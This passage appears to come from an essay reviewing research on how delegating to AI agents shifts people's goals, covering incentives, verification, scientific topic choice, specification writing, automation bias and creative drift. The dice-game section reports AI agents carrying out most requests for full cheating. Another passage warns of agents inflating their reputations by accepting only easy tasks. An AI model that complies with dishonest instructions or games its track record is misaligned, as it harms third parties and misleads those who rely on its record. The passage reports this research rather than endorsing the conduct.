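Suppose the shop has a manager who can either clean up the product catalogue or find out why customers are leaving. Both tasks have the default stakes and success rates and cost 2 by hand. At full effort, the manager could catch two thirds of the agent's errors in the catalogue but only a sixth of those in the analysis. Without an agent, both tasks give the manager 2.5, so the manager has no reason to prefer either. With an agent, the catalogue gives 4.1 and the analysis 3.1. Success at the analysis would have to be worth about a fifth more to the manager to make up the difference.

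If the two tasks are equally valuable to the owner, the manager's new preference is good for the shop. But suppose the owner values a successful analysis at 20 instead of 14. The owner would then get 11.4 if the manager did the analysis by hand, but only 8.6 from the catalogue. The manager still chooses the catalogue because the manager's own stakes haven't changed.

An owner who works alone bears all the consequences of a bad choice. In the model, access to AI never makes someone whose interests are identical to the employer's worse off, provided they judge the stakes and success rates correctly. The owner may still switch to tasks that are easier to check, but because those tasks benefit them more.

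There is also evidence that people sometimes use AI for work they can't check. Huang and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on AI advice when tasks were harder and less predictable, even where the AI was less accurate. People have more reason to want help with a hard task, and they may not notice when the help is wrong. Being easy to check makes a task more attractive to delegate, but being hard to do can also make it more attractive.

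### When employers reward what they can measure

Employers also face a checking problem, because they can only base bonuses on work they can measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employee who divides limited attention between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. The employer cannot see the employee's effort, only an imprecise measure of the results, and can pay a fixed wage plus a bonus that depends on that measure. A larger bonus for one task draws attention towards it and away from the others.

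Holmstrom and Milgrom's main example is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to teach the basic skills that are tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating.

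Holmström and Milgrom (1991) prove that an employer can do best by paying a fixed wage, even when the employer can measure some of the work well and the employee would respond strongly to a bonus. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the case for a bonus on any other task that competes with it for attention. A fixed wage only works if the employee will put in some effort without a bonus, which their model assumes.

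An agent can strengthen the incentive a bonus creates, even if the pay scheme stays the same. Suppose a shop pays its manager £1 for each product listing and nothing extra for talking to customers. A manager who writes six listings an hour by hand gives up £6 by spending an hour on the phone with customers. If an agent lets the manager finish 30 listings an hour, the same call means giving up £30. The owner may need to reduce the bonus or limit the number of listings to keep the manager giving customers as much attention as before.

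Employers can also divide the work differently. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer with two workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the rest, and offer stronger incentives to the first. Leaving the listings to an agent and the phone calls to a manager on a fixed wage would be similar. It would work less well if the manager also had to brief the agent and check its listings, because the manager would again have to divide their attention between two jobs.

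The theory is about people who answer to someone else, so it can explain why a manager neglects the phone calls but not why an owner with no bonus to earn would.

### Splitting work until someone can verify each part

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes delegating a task only if its outcome can be verified precisely. Under this rule, called "contract-first decomposition", a delegator splits any task whose outcome is too subjective, expensive or complex to verify, and keeps splitting until each part matches an available check, such as an automated test or a formal proof. The rule applies to agents as well as people, because agents increasingly pass work on to other agents.

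In a long chain of delegation, the person who made the original request cannot inspect every step. If each agent checks the work it ordered, it can catch an error before the next agent builds on it. Small, narrowly defined parts of a task are also easier to match with an agent that does them reliably. In terms of Huang and colleagues' model, splitting a task well raises the share of errors that the user can catch, which benefits both the employee and the employer.

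To follow this advice, the shop owner would replace the question of why customers left with three successive requests: a list of customers who have not ordered in 90 days, the delivery time of each one's last order, and a comparison with customers who stayed. The owner can check a few entries in each result against the shop's records and is much less likely to accept an invented explanation.

However, the owner has also replaced the question with one they can answer from the shop's records. If customers left because a rival opened with a better range, none of the three parts will show it. All three can pass their checks and the owner can still reach the wrong conclusion, because no check covers the decision to split the question this way.

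Some tasks are hard to split. Tomašev and colleagues say that open-ended research is hard to verify and needs either a highly trusted agent or expensive human oversight. For subjective work such as designing a logo, they expect a person to give repeated feedback on their preferences. Their framework can also assign parts of a job to people, so an owner could follow it and still interview the customers. But the interviews now need a separate decision and more human time, while the parts that pass a test can go ahead immediately.

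Tomašev and colleagues also warn that agents could inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. A user choosing an agent by its track record would then learn mostly how it handles easy work. They acknowledge that verification can also fail, because people disagree about subjective results and some errors emerge long after a task seems finished. They suggest giving users a period to dispute results, and lowering an agent's reputation if someone discovers an error later. They propose this framework but do not test it, so it is still unknown whether its users would drop goals that are hard to verify.

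### What 41 million papers show about scientists' topics

Scientific papers are a public record of which topics people chose to work on. The largest study of whether AI narrows that choice is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, published in *Nature* in January 2026. Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics to study scientists who use AI rather than those who develop it.

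The researchers trained a language model called BERT to recognise from titles and abstracts which papers used AI. They tested it on 1,320 papers, each labelled by three experts, who almost always agreed. BERT's F1-score was 0.875 out of 1, which combines the share of the papers it picked out that did use AI with the share of all AI papers that it found. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the collection.

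The researchers then used a second model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space where papers on similar topics lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and batches of non-AI papers, and measured how wide an area each batch covered. The typical batch of AI papers covered 4.63% less than the typical batch of non-AI papers. AI papers were more concentrated within all six disciplines, and within more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

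AI papers also led to less engagement among the scientists who built on them. Hao and colleagues found that papers citing the same earlier work cited each other 22% less when that work used AI. In a new field, papers that build on the same discovery typically respond to each other as well. The researchers found a pattern closer to a star, with many papers connected to a popular work but not to one another.

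To explain the narrowing, the researchers compared the topics where AI was used most. Popularity, earlier impact and funding priorities made almost no difference, but the amount of available data did. They suggest that AI draws scientists towards problems with plenty of data and away from those with little, such as questions about the origins of natural phenomena. Individual scientists have good reason to follow, since those who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. Universities can easily count papers and citations, so under Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory we would expect scientists to favour work that produces them.

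### Objections about size, cause and selection

According to the abstract of the *Nature* paper, AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics studied by 4.63%. This figure compares papers that use AI with papers that do not, and does not measure a decline across science as a whole. Only 0.75% of papers use AI, so an overall decline that large would be surprising. If scientists wrote their AI papers in addition to their other work, the total range of topics might not have shrunk at all. Some of the gap could also come from the wording of the papers. A language model may rate two abstracts as similar because both describe training a neural network, even if one is about rocks and the other is about proteins.

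The link between AI and plentiful data could also come from selection. A scientist who has spent ten years collecting earthquake data has an obvious use for machine learning and may adopt it without changing topic. Cases like this would produce the same link even if AI had never influenced anyone's choice of topic. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and found that the AI users still published more and had more impact, which suggests that the advantage doesn't come only from stronger scientists adopting AI. But the comparison doesn't test whether AI changed which topics they chose. The researchers also acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause, and that their method misses AI use that isn't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract.

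The study is also mostly about tools that predate agents. The most common included support vector machines, which learn to sort examples into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are widely used on images. These methods learn from data, so it makes sense that scientists used them where data was plentiful. An agent can collect data, run simulations or search old papers for measurements, so scientists who use agents might be less drawn to topics where data is already plentiful. Results from 2023 onwards, when large language models became widespread, fit the earlier pattern, but the researchers call that analysis preliminary.

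AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's AI system for predicting protein structures, appears to have broadened research. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose by 15 to 40% after AlphaFold, relative to research on proteins whose structure was already known. They have not yet found a similar shift in early drug development. Scientists could build on AlphaFold's predicted structures for neglected proteins without waiting for experiments to reveal them. An AI that fills gaps in the data can apparently have the opposite effect to one that needs a lot of data to begin with.

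*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also links AI use to greater novelty and more citations, though the results depend heavily on how scientists adopt AI. The novelty finding need not conflict with the *Nature* study, because individual papers can be more novel while staying close together as a group.

None of these studies records what scientists originally wanted to find out. A geologist who moves to a topic with more data may have given up a question they cared about or found a better way to answer it.

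### Rubies, diamonds and the streetlight effect

In an old joke, a man looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see there, not because he dropped them there. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people do something similar when they have accurate information about one option and none about the others. The experiment did not involve AI, but it avoids the selection problem in the *Nature* study because the researchers controlled who received the information.

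The 180 participants played an online game in groups of five. In each round they saw five mountains, each hiding a gem. Each mountain had a 60% chance of holding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. In one version, these were worth 1, 6 and 11. The players took turns choosing a mountain, and several could choose the same one without reducing each other's reward. The game then revealed the gems they had found, and everyone chose again. In some rounds, the players knew from the start what one of the mountains held.

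Suppose the players know where a ruby worth 6 is. An unexplored mountain is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 11 = 4 on average, so a player who explores gives up 2 in the first turn. Exploring also brings a 20% chance of finding a diamond and earning an extra 5 in the second turn, which is worth 1 on average. A player who cares only about their own reward should therefore take the ruby twice, for a total of 12. But all five players would benefit from a diamond found by one, so that average second-turn gain is 5 for the group. If nobody knows where any gem is, the players have no reason to crowd together. They can search all five mountains and expect about 13 each, so knowing where the ruby is can leave everyone worse off.

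The players behaved much as this calculation predicts. Hoelzemann and colleagues found that revealing a ruby, which was a good option but not the best, reduced the group's earnings by about 5% compared with revealing nothing. The share of unknown mountains that the group explored fell by 38.6 percentage points, and in rounds that contained a diamond, the group was 56% less likely to find one. Revealing a topaz had no significant effect, and revealing a diamond raised earnings considerably.

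Competition weakened the effect of revealing a ruby. When only the first three players to choose a mountain could earn anything from it, revealing a ruby no longer reduced earnings, although players still explored less. When only the first player could earn anything, the effect disappeared.

The researchers found a similar pattern in genetics. In 1982, a study linked Tangier disease, which causes very low HDL cholesterol, to a gene called APOA1. The link was moderately promising and attracted further research, but the disease comes from mutations in another gene, ABCA1, which scientists identified only in 1999. Gardner syndrome, a colon disorder, had received a similar number of publications, but early work turned up only weak leads. Scientists searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991.

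Across thousands of diseases, those with a moderately promising gene by 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough than those with only weak leads. A moderately promising gene delayed the breakthrough by 2.8 years on average. Human genes with a counterpart in laboratory mice are cheaper to study, so scientists tend to study them first, and whether those genes turn out to be moderately promising for a particular disease is largely luck. The researchers used this to test whether the early leads caused the delay, and the results still held. This is better evidence of cause than the link between AI and topics in the *Nature* study.

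The shop owner's dashboard resembles the ruby, because the owner knows roughly what it will deliver but can't predict what the interviews will reveal, if anything. But much of the loss in the experiment came from players leaving exploration to one another, and an owner deciding alone has nobody to leave it to. With only two turns, a lone player does best by taking the ruby. If the player can use a discovery for longer, exploring still means giving up 2 once, but it brings an average gain of 1 in every later turn, so the player comes out ahead if there are more than two later turns. An owner who would use the interview findings for a year therefore has more reason to explore than the players did.

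## How goals change when they are written down for an agent

A shop owner who decides to delegate a task to an agent still has to put it into words. A specification is the written description of a task that a user gives an agent, and it can run from one sentence to several pages. The owner who told the agent that a lost customer was someone with "no order in 90 days" might have given a colleague the same problem without defining the term.

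### One project, two readers

In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to describe the same project twice, once for a human colleague and once for an AI. They recruited software engineers, researchers and designers from their own institution, Google DeepMind, all with extensive experience of AI tools. Each participant imagined managing a new team member, picked a project that would take a few months, and had 20 minutes to write each version. The researchers varied which version came first. Participants knew the AI ran on the latest models and could write code, search the internet and produce documents, but they got no advice on how to write for either reader.

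The versions for the AI averaged 346 words, and those for the colleague averaged 175. In both, participants usually explained why the project mattered and what it should achieve. For the colleague, they concentrated on the aim and left open how to reach it. They gave the AI more direction. All 16 told it in detail what to produce, eight listed the sources it should use, and seven set conditions for when it had to stop and check with them.

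One software engineer wanted a tool to help writers develop ideas for films. His two versions differ in more than length.

| | For the colleague | For the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Why the tool is needed | Writers often start with only a broad idea | Left out |
| How a writer uses it | By talking with it, voice to voice | Through a conversation, with a template for an example but no mention of voice |
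| What it produces | Items such as a character list and a story arc | A character list with summaries, a story arc in the standard five acts, themes and title suggestions |
| Software | Suggests Angular, a framework for web applications | Requires Angular |
| Room to depart from the plan | "use this as inspiration only" | None mentioned |

The engineer's version for his colleague gives a story arc as one example of what the tool might produce, while his version for the AI requires a story arc with five acts. A colleague who knew that some films have no conventional plot could suggest a different structure, but an AI that followed its instructions would build a tool that fits every idea into five acts. The two texts don't show whether the engineer wanted five acts all along and didn't mention it to the colleague, or chose five acts because he had to write down something definite.

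Other participants kept the aim and added to it. A designer planning a home renovation gave the AI everything he had written for the colleague, plus a list of places to look, including the city's planning department and social media posts by people who had renovated recently. A researcher planning a literature review on how AI might harm disabled people gave the colleague and the AI the same background. She asked the colleague to help build a taxonomy of these harms. She gave the AI 15 steps that it "must follow strictly", none of which mentions the taxonomy, although the AI might have inferred it from the background.

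In the interviews, participants said they expected an AI to take instructions literally and to press on when it should stop and ask. One feared that if he just asked for a database, the AI would choose a sophisticated one that was hard to maintain, while a colleague would see that the project needed something simpler. Participants trusted colleagues to know their own field, and kept the text for them short out of respect for their time. Some of the extra length in the AI versions therefore supplies background that a colleague would already have, and is weak evidence of whether the goal changed.

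Nobody carried out these projects, so there are no results to compare with what participants wanted. Petridis and colleagues also did not record each participant's goal before the writing began, so it is impossible to tell which version was closer to it. Sixteen experienced users at one technology company are too few and too unusual to represent people who delegate to agents, and engineers may write detailed specifications out of professional habit. The participants' expectations were based on working with 2025 models. The researchers expect step-by-step instructions to become less necessary as AI gets better at inferring what people mean.

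### Why people stop before they have said everything

The participants had 20 minutes set aside for writing. Someone with a shop to run will probably stop sooner. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, model a person who knows exactly what they want but has to spend effort telling an AI about it. The AI knows how preferences vary across the population and, if the user tells it nothing, produces the average. The user chooses how much to say in order to minimise

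loss = fidelity error + λ × communication cost.

Fidelity error is the expected squared distance between the result and the user's preference. Communication cost is the amount of information the user gives about that preference. λ (lambda) is how burdensome each unit of information is for the user to give, relative to how much they care about a close match.

Suppose the owner wants a letter to lapsed customers and cares about how frankly it admits the shop's mistakes. On a scale of frankness, people's preferences average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1. The owner wants 2, which is franker than about 98% of people would choose. Let w be the weight the AI gives to the average preference. It is 1 if the owner says nothing and falls towards 0 as the owner says more. The letter's frankness is then 2 × (1 − w) on average, and

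fidelity error = w × (1 − w) + w² × 2²

communication cost = −½ × ln w.

The term w × (1 − w) comes from the imprecision of the owner's message, and the term w² × 2² comes from the pull towards the average. If λ is 2, the owner's options include the following.

| What the owner says | w | Average frankness of the letter | Fidelity error | λ × communication cost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about frankness | 1 | 0 | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 |
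| The amount that minimises the loss | 1/3 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| A lot more | 1/10 | 1.80 | 0.13 | 2.30 | 2.43 |

The owner wants a frankness of 2 and knows how to get closer to it, but settles for a letter that averages 1.33 because the better match isn't worth the extra explaining. If explaining were easier and λ fell to 0.25, the best w would be 1/12 and the letter's average frankness would be 1.83.

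People with more ordinary tastes say less. When λ is 2, the roughly 68% of people whose preference is within 1 of the average don't state it and accept the default. Someone who wants a frankness of 0.9 gets 0, a fidelity error of 0.81. That is a worse match than the owner gets with a much rarer preference. Even when λ is 0.25, about 46% of people accept the default.

Users in the model can also do the work by hand and get exactly what they want, and they do so when the effort is smaller than the loss from using the AI. Castro and colleagues prove that almost everyone who uses the AI gets a result that is, on average, closer to the population's average than their own preference is. If everyone uses it, the results vary less than people's preferences do.

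The user's goal never changes in this model. Fidelity error measures outcome drift, which the user knowingly accepts because removing it would take too much effort. This makes the model reassuring about the individual user, but only under the strong assumptions that users know their own preferences, that they can predict what the AI will produce, and that all results do the job equally well and differ only in how well they suit the user's taste.

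An AI's default may also differ from the average preference. Castro and colleagues show that when the AI is biased, people who accept the default take on the full bias, and those who push against it correct only part of it. By the same logic, an agent that tends to start with data analysis would be more likely to respond to a short request about keeping customers by analysing sales records. The model fits this example only loosely, because phoning customers and analysing their orders are not equally useful versions of the same thing.

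The model is theoretical, and people may leave things out for less calculated reasons. Someone who doesn't realise that a spreadsheet has missing values, for example, can't consider whether it is worth the effort to say how to handle them. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes a preliminary study in which participants struggled to state their preferences clearly. Their requests were underspecified, meaning that they left out a goal, a limit or a fact that the agent needed, and the agent made decisions for them that they noticed and questioned only afterwards.

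### Rules, examples and goals in a dice game

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether the way people give instructions changes what they ask for. Participants saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one US cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reporting earned 35 cents and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

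In study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a simple computer program in one of three ways. Study 2 had 801 participants and the same conditions, except that people in the delegation conditions could choose to report the rolls themselves. About half did. For study 2, the table counts only those who delegated and the group that had no program available.

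| Condition | What participants did | Number in study 1 | Number in study 2 | Approximate share who were honest, both studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | Reported each roll themselves | 152 | 205 | 95% |
| Rules | Told the program what to report for each possible roll | 142 | 104 | 75% |
| Examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the program | 150 | 103 | 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 153 | 99 | 15% |

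Study 1 assigned people to methods at random, so the groups should have been about equally honest to begin with. They also saw the same rolls and could earn the same amounts. The way people gave instructions is therefore the best explanation for the differences between the three delegation groups. Study 2 is weaker evidence of cause because people chose whether to delegate, and a dial might attract a different sort of person than a list of rules, but its results were very similar.

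Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the moral discomfort of asking for dishonesty outright. Someone who writes a rule to report a one as a six has to spell out the lie, while someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the program to work out how to get it. In an interview for the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, the researchers compare using the dial to asking someone to minimise your tax burden without telling them how to lie on the form. The explanation does not fully account for the rules condition, where honesty was already well below 95%, a drop the researchers had not expected.

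The 15% figure also depends on how the researchers defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and they counted only the one at the accuracy end as honest. Random choice would have put about 14% of people at that end and another 14% at the profit end. But according to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants cheated as much as they could, which is more than a quarter of everyone who used the dial. The main findings held when Köbis and colleagues compared the numbers participants reported instead of sorting people into categories.

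Most people instruct agents in ordinary language, not with a dial. The 390 participants in study 3 wrote instructions for both a human and an AI to report the rolls. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, judging by what participants said they intended, which was similar to the share in the rules condition. There was no evidence that participants asked the AI to cheat more than the human. Independent raters judged 40% of the instructions to be dishonest, perhaps because people can hint at cheating without admitting that they intend it. One participant, quoted in Scientific American, told the agent to do the right thing but added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad".

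Study 4 repeated the comparison with a tax game, in which 695 participants had to declare money they had earned and the tax went to the Red Cross. On average, they intended the AI to declare 82.9% of their income and the human 85.0%. This difference was statistically significant but far smaller than those between rules, examples and goals in the dice game.

The human agents carried out only about 25 to 40% of the requests for full cheating, even though they lost money by refusing. The AI agents carried out about 95% in the dice game and 60% in the tax game. These agents ran on models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures may not apply to current models.

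These experiments show that changing how people instruct a machine can change what they request, but the effect may differ in size for ordinary tasks. Participants knew what an honest report was and had a small financial reason to avoid one. The dial let them pursue money they may have wanted anyway without saying how the machine should get it. A shop owner who asks for a dashboard isn't requesting anything dishonest, so the experiments resemble that case less. They are closer to the case of an owner who tells an agent to win back as many customers as possible without saying whether it may invent a deadline for a discount.

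### When writing makes a goal clearer

People often start with only a rough idea of what they want, and writing it down can help them work it out. One participant in Petridis and colleagues' study said this, and others wanted an AI to help them write the specification. Earlier research found a similar pattern in crowdsourcing, where people post small jobs online for strangers to do. Those posting complex or creative jobs often had a vague sense of their needs, and refined their instructions after seeing work that wasn't what they wanted.

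*A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) recommends treating a request to an AI as a work specification, with a goal, limits and a way to check the result. If the user leaves these out, the AI fills the gaps with plausible defaults. Writing them down lets the user see choices that would otherwise be hidden. An owner who rereads the definition "no order in 90 days" may realise that the customers they care about are those who used to order every month, and rewrite it to match, which makes the written goal better than their first idea.

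Experimental evidence indicates that help with specifying a task improves the result. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026), 297 workers each wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, 153 randomly selected workers used an interface that prompted them to specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. The other 144 used an ordinary chat interface, which everyone used for the second brief.

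Workers who received the prompts wrote briefs that were more clearly framed, better organised and easier to act on. They kept this advantage on the second brief, when they also gave the AI clearer goals without any prompting. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, did not register their analysis plan in advance, so the results need to be replicated. They also chose the writing tasks, so the better briefs show that specifying a task can help someone do it well, but not that it brings the result closer to that person's own purpose.

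*AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability* (2026) studied goals that people set for themselves. Goals set with a chatbot were much more specific than those set with a questionnaire or in the control group. People with more specific goals made slightly more progress, but specificity did not reliably predict progress once the researchers accounted for other factors. Making a goal more specific can also change it. Someone who wants to get fitter and ends up planning to run five kilometres by June may have worked out what they meant, or may have settled for something easy to measure.

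The goal can also depend on who supplies the specifics. In the interface that Kewenig and colleagues tested, AI generated the options for each task, so it influenced which goals came to mind. According to an analysis of real conversations that they cite, the AI made 11 to 26% of the contributions that shaped the user's goal, and users appear to overestimate their own share. If an AI asks the owner which customers matter most, the question could lead them back to the original problem, whereas a choice between three kinds of dashboard would make the request more specific without raising the possibility of a phone call.

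People may dislike questions about their goals even when the questions are useful. The workers who received such prompts wrote better briefs than the others, but rated the AI as less helpful and the task as more mentally demanding. An owner who can skip the questions and get the dashboard sooner may well do so.

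## How people come to accept a result they did not ask for

The shop owner asked for ways to keep customers, received a dashboard, and now has to decide whether it is good enough. Automation bias could lead them to accept it too easily.

Researchers distinguish two errors. A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because an automated system failed to report it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong recommendation without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The owner makes an omission error if the dashboard leaves out late deliveries and they never open the complaint emails. The owner makes a commission error if they send lapsed customers a discount the agent recommended, even though the emails show that people left because of lost parcels.

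### A simulated cockpit

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the founding experiments in 1999. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes it in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short trials in a simple flight simulator. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, pressed a button when they passed certain points on a map, and watched a set of gauges.

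Half the students had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong recommendation on six. The experimenters told these students that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and map were always right.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, out of the six the aid did not report | 2.44 | 0.18 |
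| Wrong recommendations followed, out of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it did not report, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong recommendations. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

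These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 82% on average when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds, but they reported this feeling after the flights, so it may have resulted from relying on the aid.

The aid still improved their overall score. It gained them about 11 correct responses on the 88 events it handled correctly and lost them about 6 on the other 12. At those rates, the aid would start to do more harm than good if it got about a fifth of events wrong. This estimate assumes that people would not become more careful as the aid got worse, and that every event matters equally, which is not true in a real cockpit.

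Professional pilots make similar errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which a warning system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire, yet nearly all the pilots shut down the engine. Afterwards, they said the warning alone was not enough evidence of a fire. Radiologists at every level of experience also read mammograms less accurately when a computer gives a wrong recommendation.

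### Why warnings only partly help

Skitka's team tested several remedies with another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Neither adding a second crew member nor showing the word "Verify" beside every recommendation reduced either kind of error. Students whose training explained the two errors and how to avoid them followed an average of 2.59 wrong recommendations out of six, compared with 3.84 after the usual training. This explanation had no effect on omission errors, in which people miss an event the system did not report and so have no recommendation to prompt a check.

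Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed this research and argued that automation bias depends heavily on attention. They linked it to complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system that seems to be working. Complacency appears when people are doing several things at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. A long run of good results can make it worse because people learn that skipping the check usually causes no problems.

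On this account, a shop owner who opens the dashboard between deliveries may never compare it with what they asked for. They would be even less likely to do so if the agent had already produced ten good results in a row.

But these experiments measure whether people accept wrong outputs on fixed tasks. A student who missed a gauge reading in the simulator had still agreed to watch the gauges, and could not decide to care only about keeping the target centred. Goal substitution requires a person to adopt a different goal, so research on automation bias supports it only indirectly, by showing that people pay less attention to what a system leaves out. If the agent's report never mentions phoning customers, the owner may stop thinking about the calls, which is one way they could come to drop the original goal.

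### Trusting an answer before and after seeing it

An owner can trust an agent to act alone, or look at its work and then decide whether to use it. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, measured these two decisions separately in the same people. They ran 24 matches of a quiz game in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. Each team had up to three people and two agents.

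In one part of the game, anyone, including the agents, could interrupt a question to answer it. A wrong answer could lose points and shut the whole team out of the question. Teams could not see an agent's answer in advance, but they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. One question began with a description of a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat. An agent interrupted with "Willy Wonka" and reported 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the agent's team immediately asked to mute it.

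Recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team muted an agent, so people were delegating based on what they had seen work. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more by muting agents than they would have by leaving them active. However, 73% of the muting decisions came later than ideal, often after the agent had already lost points for the team.

In the other part, the team agreed on its own answer, then saw the agents' answers, confidence scores and explanations before giving a final answer. Seeing the agents' work raised the teams' accuracy from about 43% to about 82%. In the final version of the paper, Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.7% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer and gave up a correct answer of their own for an agent's wrong one in only 1.5% of cases.

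The quiz players' lower rate is not directly comparable with the students' 65% in the simulator, which counts only occasions when the aid was wrong. The quiz figure also includes many occasions when the agents were right and could not have misled anyone. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams that had started with the right one gave it up more than 10% of the time. The quiz players were also experts and had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. That may have protected them, although the researchers did not test a version without the first answer.

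Teams could also be misled by having their own answer. If one agent agreed with a team's wrong answer while the other had the right one, the team failed to switch 60.7% of the time. A shop owner who already suspects that prices are the problem might likewise stop looking for other causes once an agent agrees.

Teams that had no answer, or weren't confident in the one they had, adopted an agent's answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was right in 73.4% of these cases, so this was often a sensible choice. Teams also got better at picking the right agent when the two disagreed, which suggests that they weren't just accepting any answer they were given. People often begin a project without a settled idea of what they want, and they may adopt an agent's idea just as readily.

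The quiz can't show whether they are, because every question had a correct answer and no team could choose a different question. The researchers also wrote questions to exploit known AI weaknesses, and the agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are much weaker than current ones.

### When the goal develops during the work

A person making a film or a poster often works out what they want as they go. For *Creative Intent as an Evolving Shared State*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who make videos with AI, half of them novices. They use "intent drift" to describe how a finished video can end up different from its creator's original idea. The idea becomes a script, then a storyboard, then images, then video. At each step, the AI has to add details that the creator didn't specify, and the next step builds on those details.

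Ten of the 12 creators said they had trouble turning what they wanted into professional visual terms, such as shot size or composition. Prompts that lacked these terms often led to results they had not expected. Some creators also worried that the AI's familiar story patterns would "pull the original direction off course".

Creators strongly resisted regenerating a whole video to fix one part, because they wanted to keep the segments that already worked. If a tool makes it hard to fix a single shot, a creator may well accept a flaw they would have rejected at the start.

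Conversation can also make it unclear which parts of an idea are essential. A creator might insist that the main character relearn how to understand music after losing their hearing, then mention a science-fiction film as a loose reference for the atmosphere. An AI could give the two remarks equal weight. Jin and colleagues built a tool that lets creators mark the points that must stay and revise them later. In a test with 30 people, the tool helped preserve the points that creators had confirmed, but the boundary between those points and the parts left to the AI was hard to maintain from one stage to the next.

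Intent drift is a video's departure from the original idea, while outcome drift is its departure from what the creator would still want on reflection. A video that departs from the first idea may be the one its creator now prefers. Jin and colleagues treat intent as something that should develop during the work. Their interviews with 12 people, recruited through creative communities, social media and referrals, are useful evidence of how drift happens, but they can't show how common it is.

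### Looking at ideas before pictures

People may also accept a result because they see it before considering alternatives. Designers call this fixation, a tendency to stay close to an early solution. Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs. Fixation*, give the example of someone who asks an AI to make a street scene feel livelier. The AI changes the time of day, and the user accepts this as roughly right and never sees a version with groups of people in the street.

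The researchers built a tool that makes images in two stages. A user who wants a poster first sees a grid of short ideas from fields as different as mythology and internet culture, and can edit these or add their own. The tool makes a finished image only after the user picks an idea. When the user asks for a change, the tool offers several ways to interpret the request. Users can return to the ideas at any time.

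Twenty-four people each spent one session making posters with this tool and another making them with ChatGPT. Both ran on the same models. Each poster had to encourage a habit, such as spending less time on phones, and people could make more than one per session.

| Average per person | Two-stage tool | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas turned into images | 2.88 | 2.04 |
| Requests for changes per idea | 1.56 | 2.94 |
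| Novelty of the final images, out of 5 | 3.22 | 2.41 |

Raters found no significant difference in how useful the images would be in promoting the habit. Since the task was to promote it, a more original poster that works no better is an improvement only if the person also wanted originality. The ChatGPT users were not completely fixated, since they tried about two ideas on average.

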